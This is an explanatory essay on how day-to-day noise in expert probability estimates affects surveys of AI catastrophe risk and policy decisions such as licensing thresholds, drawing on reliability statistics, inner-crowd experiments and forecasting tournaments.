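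where R is the reliability of a single answer. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If R is 0.6, a second answer raises reliability to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75.

| Answers averaged | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The formula overstates reliability if an expert gives all the answers in one sitting. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a mood that lasts all day. Two answers that day then have a reliability of 0.67 instead of 0.75, and more answers that day could not raise it above 0.75.

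### A second answer from the same person

A more reliable average is closer to what the person thinks, but whether it is also closer to the truth depends on how much of the person's error was noise. Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants answered all eight and then, without warning, had to give a second, different guess for each, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian psychology students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), which also reports the original figures. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

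| Experiment | Gap | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was slightly more accurate than either guess every time. In the larger of the two Belgian groups, the typical miss (the square root of the error) fell from 24.3 percentage points for the first guess to 23.3 for the average.

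We can also calculate the noise from these figures. The squared error of an average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the guesses. In that same group, the mean of the two squared errors is 602, which is 61 more than the squared error of the average, so the squared gap averaged 244 and the noise SD was about 11 points. The same calculation gives 13 points for the Belgian students who waited three weeks, and 13 and 16 for the original groups. These estimates are close to the 10 to 15 points in the Dutch survival surveys, although the instruction to give a different guess must have increased them.

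These two experiments give mixed evidence on whether waiting three weeks between guesses helps. It should help, because people who have forgotten their first guess make more independent errors. But the delay significantly increased the gain over the first guess only in the original experiment, and the gain over the second guess only in the replication.

Another way to make the second answer more independent is to have people argue against their first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events. Half then answered again. The other half were told to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new estimate based on those reasons. Averaging a student's two answers reduced the error by 0.3% when the student had just answered again and by 4.1% when the student had argued against the first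 answer. Averaging the first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1%.

The advantage of self-criticism may depend on how researchers measure accuracy. White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found no difference between the two sets of instructions. They used a measure meant to be unaffected by how often students repeated their first date, which was 20% of the time for those who simply answered again and 1% for the self-critics. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that the whole purpose of the technique was to get people to move off their first answer. They seem right about that, but an advantage that disappears under another reasonable measure is fragile.

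### What a second person adds

By far the largest test took place in Dutch casinos. For several weeks in each of three years, visitors could guess the number of objects in a transparent champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed almost 1.2 million guesses, including repeated guesses from about 60,000 people each year. It measured the error in each guess on a logarithmic scale and split it into a bias that everyone shared, a lasting personal bias, and noise.

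Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging different people's guesses also reduces the personal biases, because some people guess too high and others too low. An unlimited number of guesses from one person is therefore as good, on average, as one guess from each of

1 + (noise variance / variance of personal bias)

people. This came to about 1.5 once van Dolder and van den Assem had removed the effect of learning. Even with the benefit of learning, any number of guesses from one person was barely better than two people's guesses.

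Averaging two guesses from the same player reduced squared error by 16–18% relative to a single guess when the player submitted them together, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. But players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

The expression above equals 1/R if personal biases are the only reason people's settled judgments differ. That is a reasonable assumption for AI experts who are all estimating one risk from much the same evidence. With a reliability of 0.6, questioning one expert would then be worth no more than asking about 1.7 experts once each, no matter how many times the question was repeated. A second expert is therefore more useful for estimating the risk, though asking the first expert again is the better way to learn what that expert thinks.

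### A survey of 400 experts

Suppose 400 experts each give one AI catastrophe estimate, and their answers are normally distributed in log-odds, centred on 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, a little above the range suggested by the Dutch surveys. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.64 from the total variance of 4.0 leaves 3.36 for the settled judgments. Their standard deviation is therefore √3.36, or 1.83, and the reliability of the answers is 3.36/4.0, or 0.84.

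Noise barely affects the precision of the mean log-odds. Alone, it would produce a standard error of 0.8/√400, or 0.04. Differences between experts alone would produce one of 0.092. The squares of these errors add, so the total standard error is 0.100. Removing all the noise would improve precision about as much as recruiting another 76 experts. If researchers can pay for 800 answers, asking 800 people once gives a standard error of 0.071, while asking 400 people twice gives 0.096.

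Noise matters more for the spread of opinion. It makes the answers more spread out than the views behind them, so the survey overstates how much the experts disagree, especially at the extremes.

| Estimate | Experts who answer this | Experts whose settled judgment is this |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Above 50% | 28 | 22 |
| Below 1% | 82 | 74 |
| Below 0.1% | 10 | 6 |

The survey identifies the individuals who expect catastrophe even less reliably than it counts them. Of the 28 experts who answer above 50%, only about 17 have a settled judgment that high. The other 11 or so happened to answer high that day, and about five experts whose settled judgment is above 50% happened to answer lower. Asking everyone twice and averaging each person's two answers would raise reliability to 0.91 and bring the spread of answers closer to the spread of opinion.

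### Means and medians

Noise that is symmetric in log-odds is lopsided in percentages. An expert whose settled judgment is 1% will answer 2.2% when the noise is one standard deviation upward and 0.45% when it is one standard deviation downward. The upward miss is more than twice as large, so the expert's average percentage is too high. For very small probabilities, the noise multiplies the average by

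exp(noise SD² / 2) = exp(0.32) = 1.38

which is an increase of 38%. The increase gets smaller as the probability rises.

| Settled judgment | Average answer in percentage terms | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 38% |
| 1% | 1.36% | 36% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 29% |
| 20% | 22.7% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | None |

Above 50%, the noise lowers the average instead. It doesn't change the expert's median answer at any probability, because half of the noise is upward and half is downward on either scale.

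In the survey of 400 experts, the arithmetic mean of the settled judgments would be about 12.3%, and noise raises it to 13.4%. This 9% increase is well below 38% because most of the mean comes from experts with high estimates, which noise raises proportionally little or even lowers. The 1.1-point shift is about as large as the mean's standard error. Surveying 40,000 experts would cut that standard error to a tenth, but the mean would still be 1.1 points too high.

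The survey median stays at 5% in this example because the settled judgments are symmetric in log-odds. When they are asymmetric, noise can shift the median. If 60% of experts have a settled judgment of 1% and the other 40% have one of 20%, the median settled judgment is 1%, but with noise of 0.8 the median answer is 2.1%. The middle answer now comes from someone in the lower group who happened to answer high. The median is still a good way to limit the effect of a few wild answers.

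Real forecasts also show the pull towards 50%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied ways of combining probabilities from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Averaging the percentages of untrained forecasters reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by 0.07, but the average also had more bias and less information than a typical forecast, which worsened the score by 0.02. Larger crowds did not remove the bias, but averaging on an unbounded scale very similar to log-odds avoided nearly all of it.

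### Errors that everyone shares

The casino guesses show the limits of averaging. The arithmetic means were between 346% and 911% too high because a few enormous guesses dominated them. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore preferred the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. It was only 19% too low in 2013 but 86% too high in 2015, even though the 2015 figure combined more than 400,000 guesses. The 2015 players had collectively overestimated how many chips fit in the glass, and adding more guesses of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of that shared error.

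People who forecast AI progress can share a misjudgment too. In the 2022 existential risk tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, participants forecast how AI systems would score on three benchmarks and when one would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, so averaging more of their forecasts could not have corrected the error.

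A survey's date can also move everyone at once. Imagine that a frightening film about AI comes out the week before the survey. It contains no evidence, but it leaves most respondents slightly gloomier for a few days. Their noise is no longer independent, and averaging removes much less of it:

noise variance of the mean = noise variance × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c]

Here n is the number of respondents and c is the correlation between two people's noise. With 400 people, noise of 0.8 and no correlation, noise contributes 0.04 to the standard error, as before. With a correlation of 0.05, it contributes 0.18, nearly twice as much as the differences between experts do. At that correlation, recruiting more people cannot bring noise's contribution below 0.179.

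A single survey can't reveal a shift that moves everyone's answers together, because the spread of answers still looks normal. To detect one, researchers could send invitations over several months, assigning the dates at random. If answers jump in the week a film about AI catastrophe comes out and then fall back, the film probably caused a temporary change. If answers rise after a real incident and stay high, people may have updated on evidence.

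### The Bias-Information-Noise model

When outcomes are known, researchers can estimate how much of a group's error comes from noise and how much from other causes. The Bias-Information-Noise model, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, imagines adding up every signal that bears on an event, including signals that nobody has seen yet. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster forms an impression of that total from the signals they have noticed, some of which are irrelevant. Three quantities describe the impressions:

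- Bias is the average impression minus the average true total.
- Information is the covariance between the impressions and the true totals. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the variance in the impressions that is left after subtracting the information.

The model then converts impressions to probabilities, on the assumption that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. All three quantities are on the probit scale, which turns a probability into a position on a normal curve and, like log-odds, has no upper or lower limit.

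Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They looked at forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and phrased every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The project had randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probabilistic reasoning or to teams that discussed their forecasts. Each year it also named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and grouped them in teams.

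| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Cut in Brier score from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals → trained individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals → trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 8.1% |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 16.9% |

A group's values differ between rows because Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to each pair of groups separately. The superforecaster comparison also used fewer questions, 140 instead of 191. A bias of 0.46 would make someone with no information and no noise answer 33% when the right answer was 19%.

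The course worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was meant to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates. Teamwork also cut the Brier score by 6.0% through reduced bias and 3.8% through added information, and selection cut it by 10.0% and 6.4% in the same ways. Noise reduction was still the largest part of the improvement each time. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise completely would roughly halve the Brier score of an ordinary group. The superforecasters are a weaker comparison than the other two because the project chose them for their accuracy rather than assigning them at random.

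The model's noise includes more than occasion noise, so we can't conclude that half of forecasting error comes from people changing their answers from day to day. In the model, the forecasters in a group are interchangeable, so someone who gives the same exaggerated answer every time also adds to the noise. This noise includes what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call level noise and stable pattern noise.

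By a rough conversion, the noise in the table corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 log-odds for untrained individuals and about 1.4 for superforecasters, compared with 0.45 to 0.7 in the Dutch surveys. Part of the gap may arise because Satopää and colleagues changed answers of 0% and 100% to 0.01% and 99.99%, which are still extreme values on an unbounded scale. Most of the rest is probably lasting disagreement, which would not show up as noise in a retest.

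### Why the model can't be fitted to catastrophe

The model separates information from noise based on whether forecasts were higher for events that later happened. We can't make that comparison for AI catastrophe because there are no outcomes yet. If some experts answer 2% and others 20%, the more worried experts may have noticed a real danger or may be responding to something irrelevant, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Bias can't be estimated either, since it is defined relative to how often the events happen.

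Waiting wouldn't solve this, even if researchers asked about catastrophe in each five-year period for the rest of the century. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives to score them, so every scored period would resolve as "no" or, at worst, as a disaster that humanity survived. If every period resolved as "no", the best score would go to whoever gave the lowest probabilities, whether that person was well informed or had never thought about the question.

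The aggregation paper by Satopää and colleagues uses a related method that needs no outcomes. It estimates only the minimum amount of noise, based on the limit to how much well-calibrated forecasters without noise can disagree. Two such forecasters could rarely answer 1% and 99% about the same event, because whether or not it happened, one of them would see an outcome they had correctly given a 1% chance. The method assumes that forecasters have no bias and all started from the same known probability. AI forecasters don't agree on a starting probability, and the minimum would again include lasting disagreement along with occasion noise.

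### Resolved AI questions as a substitute

An alternative is to score the same people on AI questions that do resolve. The tournament allows a first test because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero for every type of risk.

This could mean that short-term skill has no connection with views about catastrophe, but accuracy over 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4, the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.84, and the accuracy scores have a reliability of only 0.1. The observed correlation would then be 0.4 × √(0.84 × 0.1), or about 0.12, which would be hard to tell from zero with the tournament's 169 participants. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of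 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.2, which could probably be told from zero. The result is therefore evidence against a strong connection, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Even fewer questions are about AI itself, and those are closely related. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so they are closer to one test than to four. The Bias-Information-Noise model, by contrast, assumes independent events, and Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison.

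The experts were less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters were, but that is not enough reason to trust their higher estimates of AI risk. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where they expected more progress than there was. For example, direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be right. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Even a proven record of predicting AI's abilities would not be enough, because a catastrophe estimate also depends on whether anyone will be able to control AI, and people who agree about its abilities can still disagree about that.

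Short-term questions are a better guide to occasion noise, which may be partly a personal habit, than to bias or information. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in one half of a year tended to do the same in the other half. Someone who gives erratic answers about next year's benchmarks may well give erratic answers about extinction. But a retest of the catastrophe question would measure that noise directly. Measuring bias and information requires outcomes, and both are less likely than noise to carry over from forecasts about a mathematics competition to forecasts about catastrophe.

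## When does the noise matter for policy?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Such numbers had circulated among AI researchers for years, but *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios article, reported that lawmakers and the public were now hearing them too, often without knowing that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A legislator who hears "10%" has to decide how much to rely on it. Critics have argued that it deserves almost no weight, though rarely because of occasion noise.

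### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a trusted model, which partly works for asteroid strikes because physics governs them. The third is personal judgment. They find neither similar cases nor a trusted model for AI catastrophe, and they call probabilities based on judgment alone "feelings dressed up as numbers". A record of accurate forecasts might make up for the missing justification, but nobody has one for anything like extinction.

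They object to governments basing policy on these probabilities. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events, and they don't mind companies or academics using them. But they hold that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification, and that an unexplained number doesn't count as one.

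Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) extends the argument. It says that even with a sound probability, a cost-benefit calculation would fail because nobody knows the effects of the policies either. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might increase the risk of catastrophe by creating single points of failure. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects on more philosophical grounds that no outcome that leaves anyone alive to check would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. If AI goes well, the person who gave the estimate can point to the other 70%.

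### Which complaints are about noise?

"Unreliable" covers several different complaints here, and occasion noise has little to do with most of them.

The lack of similar past cases is a problem of validity. An expert who arrived at the same 10% estimate every week for a year would be no better able to justify it.

Noise makes a track record harder to establish because it makes accuracy scores less precise. But Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of how hard this can be involves no noise. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing by Brier score that this forecaster is worse would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. Both forecasters would give the same answers on a retest, even though one overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor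 of 10,000.

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe far more than occasion noise can explain. In the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the estimates were roughly normal in log-odds, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3.0. Occasion noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 would account for only 7% of the variance, and removing it would narrow the range to about 0.27% to 11%.

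Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss the remaining problem, instability within one person's estimates. They say the tournament might give different numbers if someone repeated it today, but a repeat would mix noise with new evidence and perhaps new participants. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich comes closer to the problem in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, where he doubts that most people who answer AI surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". Hasty answers are probably noisier, and this is the one complaint that researchers could test now.

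### Replies from people who use the numbers

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that the alternative to numbers is vaguer words. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and people might want to act differently in the two cases. The essay also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone can say 50% about both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, and a listener who wants to know the difference can ask. This seems right, and it applies to noise as well, since a stated 10% doesn't show whether the forecaster would say 10% again next month. But the argument answers an objection to using such probabilities in principle, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't make. Alexander also cites evidence that top forecasters' exact figures carry information, but that evidence comes from questions with known outcomes.

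A stronger reply is that policy rarely needs an exact figure. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an expert says 5% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that some critics put the risk far below 1%, and that even 1% would seem to justify drastic measures if billions of lives are at stake. The threshold argument therefore supports modest precautions better than it supports a halt to AI development.

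Uncertainty also affects arguments against restricting AI, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but that is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. Inaction is risky too, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if AI advances very quickly, waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time to prepare.

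Forecasts ought to change with the news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Defenders of experts who would give a different number if asked again can cite such updates, but these don't justify an equally large change when nothing has happened.

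### One adviser and two thresholds

Suppose a minister has one adviser, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%. The adviser's noise SD is 0.8 log-odds, the same illustrative figure as for the 400 imaginary experts. The minister would require companies to report dangerous incidents if the risk were above 1%, and would require a licence for every large AI model if it were above 5%.

| Threshold | Distance below 10%, in log-odds | Distance in noise SDs | Chance that the settled judgment is below the threshold |
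|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 18% |

Noise hardly matters for the decision about incident reports. But for licences, there is nearly a one in five chance that the adviser's settled judgment doesn't support the policy.

These chances assume a flat prior, meaning that before the adviser spoke, the minister considered every settled judgment equally plausible on the log-odds scale. A settled judgment between 0.01% and 0.1% would then have been as plausible as one between 10% and 53%. The chances describe only what the adviser thinks, not the real risk. The adviser and the minister must also mean the same event, and they may not. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others include lesser disasters.

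An 18% chance of error may also sound worse than it is. Suppose the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and licensing would certainly prevent it at a cost of $5 billion, so licensing breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 5%. If the minister treats the adviser's settled judgment as the right probability, licensing gains $7.2 billion on average. Finding out the settled judgment exactly before deciding would add only about $0.26 billion, because a settled judgment below 5% is usually not far below, and licensing then wastes little money. Noise costs more when the adviser's answer is close to the threshold. If the adviser had said 5%, licensing would gain only $1.4 billion on average, and finding out the settled judgment would add about $1 billion.

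### Pulling the answer towards a group

The minister usually knows something about what other experts think, so a flat prior throws information away. The adjustment for extreme answers from Revelle's chapter, known as Kelley's formula after the psychometrician Truman Kelley, makes use of it:

best guess = reliability × answer + (1 − reliability) × group average

*Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) gives the variance of the remaining error. The standard deviation of that error is the noise SD times √reliability. If the settled judgments and the noise are both normally distributed in log-odds, we can recalculate the minister's chances for different groups.

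| Settled judgments in the adviser's group | Reliability | Best guess | Chance below 5% | Chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | – | 10% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Centred on 5%, SD 1.83 | 0.84 | 9.0% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Centred on 1%, SD 1.83 | 0.84 | 7.0% | 31% | 0.3% |
| Centred on 1%, SD 0.8 | 0.50 | 3.2% | 79% | 1.7% |
| Centred on 20%, SD 0.8 | 0.50 | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The group centred on 5% with an SD of 1.83 is the hypothetical survey of 400 experts, and using it barely changes the result. If the group largely agrees on 1%, the decision about licences reverses, because the adviser probably just answered high that day. The decision about incident reports is the same in every row.

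Choosing the group is a problem because, as Brennan points out, a person has in theory as many adjusted estimates as groups they belong to. The adviser might be an AI researcher, an economist by training and a member of a safety organisation. Each group has its own average, so the minister could get almost any answer about licences by choosing which group to use.

Kelley's formula also gives poor estimates for people whose settled views are unusual. If the adviser's settled judgment really is 10%, in the group tightly clustered around 1%, the formula will keep pulling it down to about 3%. That is a sensible guess for a stranger, but a bad one for someone the minister hired because they had seen something the rest of the group had missed.

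### Comparing two policies

The minister can't tell from a single probability what a policy would achieve. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it is often unclear whether someone giving an estimate has already assumed that governments and companies will act to reduce the risk. The minister needs two estimates, one with licensing and one without.

Noise can matter far more here. Suppose the adviser's settled judgments are 10% without licensing and 8% with it, a difference of 0.24 log-odds. If the minister asks for the estimates on separate occasions, the difference between them has a noise SD of 1.13, and there is a 41% chance that the adviser will seem to think licensing raises the risk. Asking for both at once should help a lot, because whatever makes the adviser gloomy that day will raise both numbers. But even if the noise in the two answers correlates at 0.95, the noise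 SD of the difference is 0.25, about as large as the effect.

### Why a steady number isn't necessarily a better one

If the adviser gives 10% again a few months later, the chance that their settled judgment is below 5% falls from 18% to 9% under the flat prior, provided they worked out the second answer afresh. If they repeated the first answer from memory, the chance is still 18%, and repeating it in more interviews wouldn't change that.

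Publishing a number adds a reason to stick to it. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that people who had to write down a first estimate then neglected new information, which made their final estimates less accurate. They traced this mainly to an inner desire to be consistent. With AI there is also social pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to AI safety, which would make it awkward to lower.

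An experiment at the University of Bonn shows that such pressure can stop consistency from indicating accuracy. Students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the correct number was the same for both. Some also knew that another participant would choose whom to hire for a third task based only on how closely each candidate's two estimates agreed. These students' two estimates correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.37 for students without that incentive. Closer agreement went with greater accuracy among the students without the incentive, but not among those competing to be hired. A government that chose its AI advisers for the consistency of their estimates could expect the same result.

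A written method can also produce a steady number. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, multiplied his probabilities for a chain of claims about AI to get 42.2%, then averaged that with superforecasters' median of 0.88%, giving the superforecasters a weight of 60%. He would get 17.42% again if he repeated the calculation, but he calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The 80% weight he used the year before would give 9.1%, and averaging in log-odds with the 60% weight would give 4.9%.

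His previous estimate, a year earlier, was 3.38%. By his own account, most of the rise came from dropping his old way of adjusting for other considerations. Had he kept it, his new view of the evidence would have raised his estimate only to about 4.1%. He had reasons for the change, so it wasn't occasion noise, but a minister who relied on his number would have seen it quintuple in a year mainly because he changed how he adjusted it.

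A forecaster who settled on 10% years ago and has ignored the subject since would look more reliable on a retest than a colleague who followed the evidence and thought the question through each time.

### What a policymaker can do

Asking the adviser again is the only response aimed purely at occasion noise. It delays the decision by weeks or months and does not correct lasting errors. It makes sense when the answer is near a threshold and the decision can wait.

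The minister could ask for a range instead. Under the flat prior, the 95% range for the adviser's settled judgment is about 2.3% to 35%, accounting only for noise. The adviser's own doubts about the risk call for a separate range, which might be wider. Ranges discourage people from reading too much into one figure, but a range of 2% to 35% doesn't settle whether to license models when the threshold is 5%. If the adviser is biased, the whole range will also be in the wrong place.

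Averaging estimates from many people reduces both noise and personal biases, but it requires recruiting those people and doesn't remove any error they share. It can also hide one person's well-founded warning among a hundred uninformed answers.

Some policies are worthwhile across the whole plausible range of probabilities. Climate researchers have developed methods for finding them, because their economic models disagree and nobody knows how much to trust each one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes robust decision-making, which can draw on several models without assigning each a probability. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whatever happens. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025),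 people with very different expectations agreed on measures such as independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

This approach makes noise largely irrelevant and is probably the best default for cheap measures, but it can't settle the hardest choices. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open models would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also favours investments that are useful across scenarios, but warns that many of them may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives within a few years. Someone also still has to decide which range of risk is plausible, because a policy that is useful even if the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

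Finally, the minister could refuse to use a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction, dislikes the practice of exchanging such estimates. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Cosmos Institute observes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, by funding several approaches, preferring cheap and reversible steps, and setting limits on observable harms. Such limits are useful because people can check whether AI systems have crossed them.

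Avoiding numbers makes disagreements harder to see, because two officials can both call a risk "serious" when one means 1% and the other 30%. It also doesn't remove the noise from the judgment. An adviser whose estimate would have been 4% one week and 12% the next may oppose licensing the first week and support it the second, and without the numbers it will be harder to notice that nothing else has changed.
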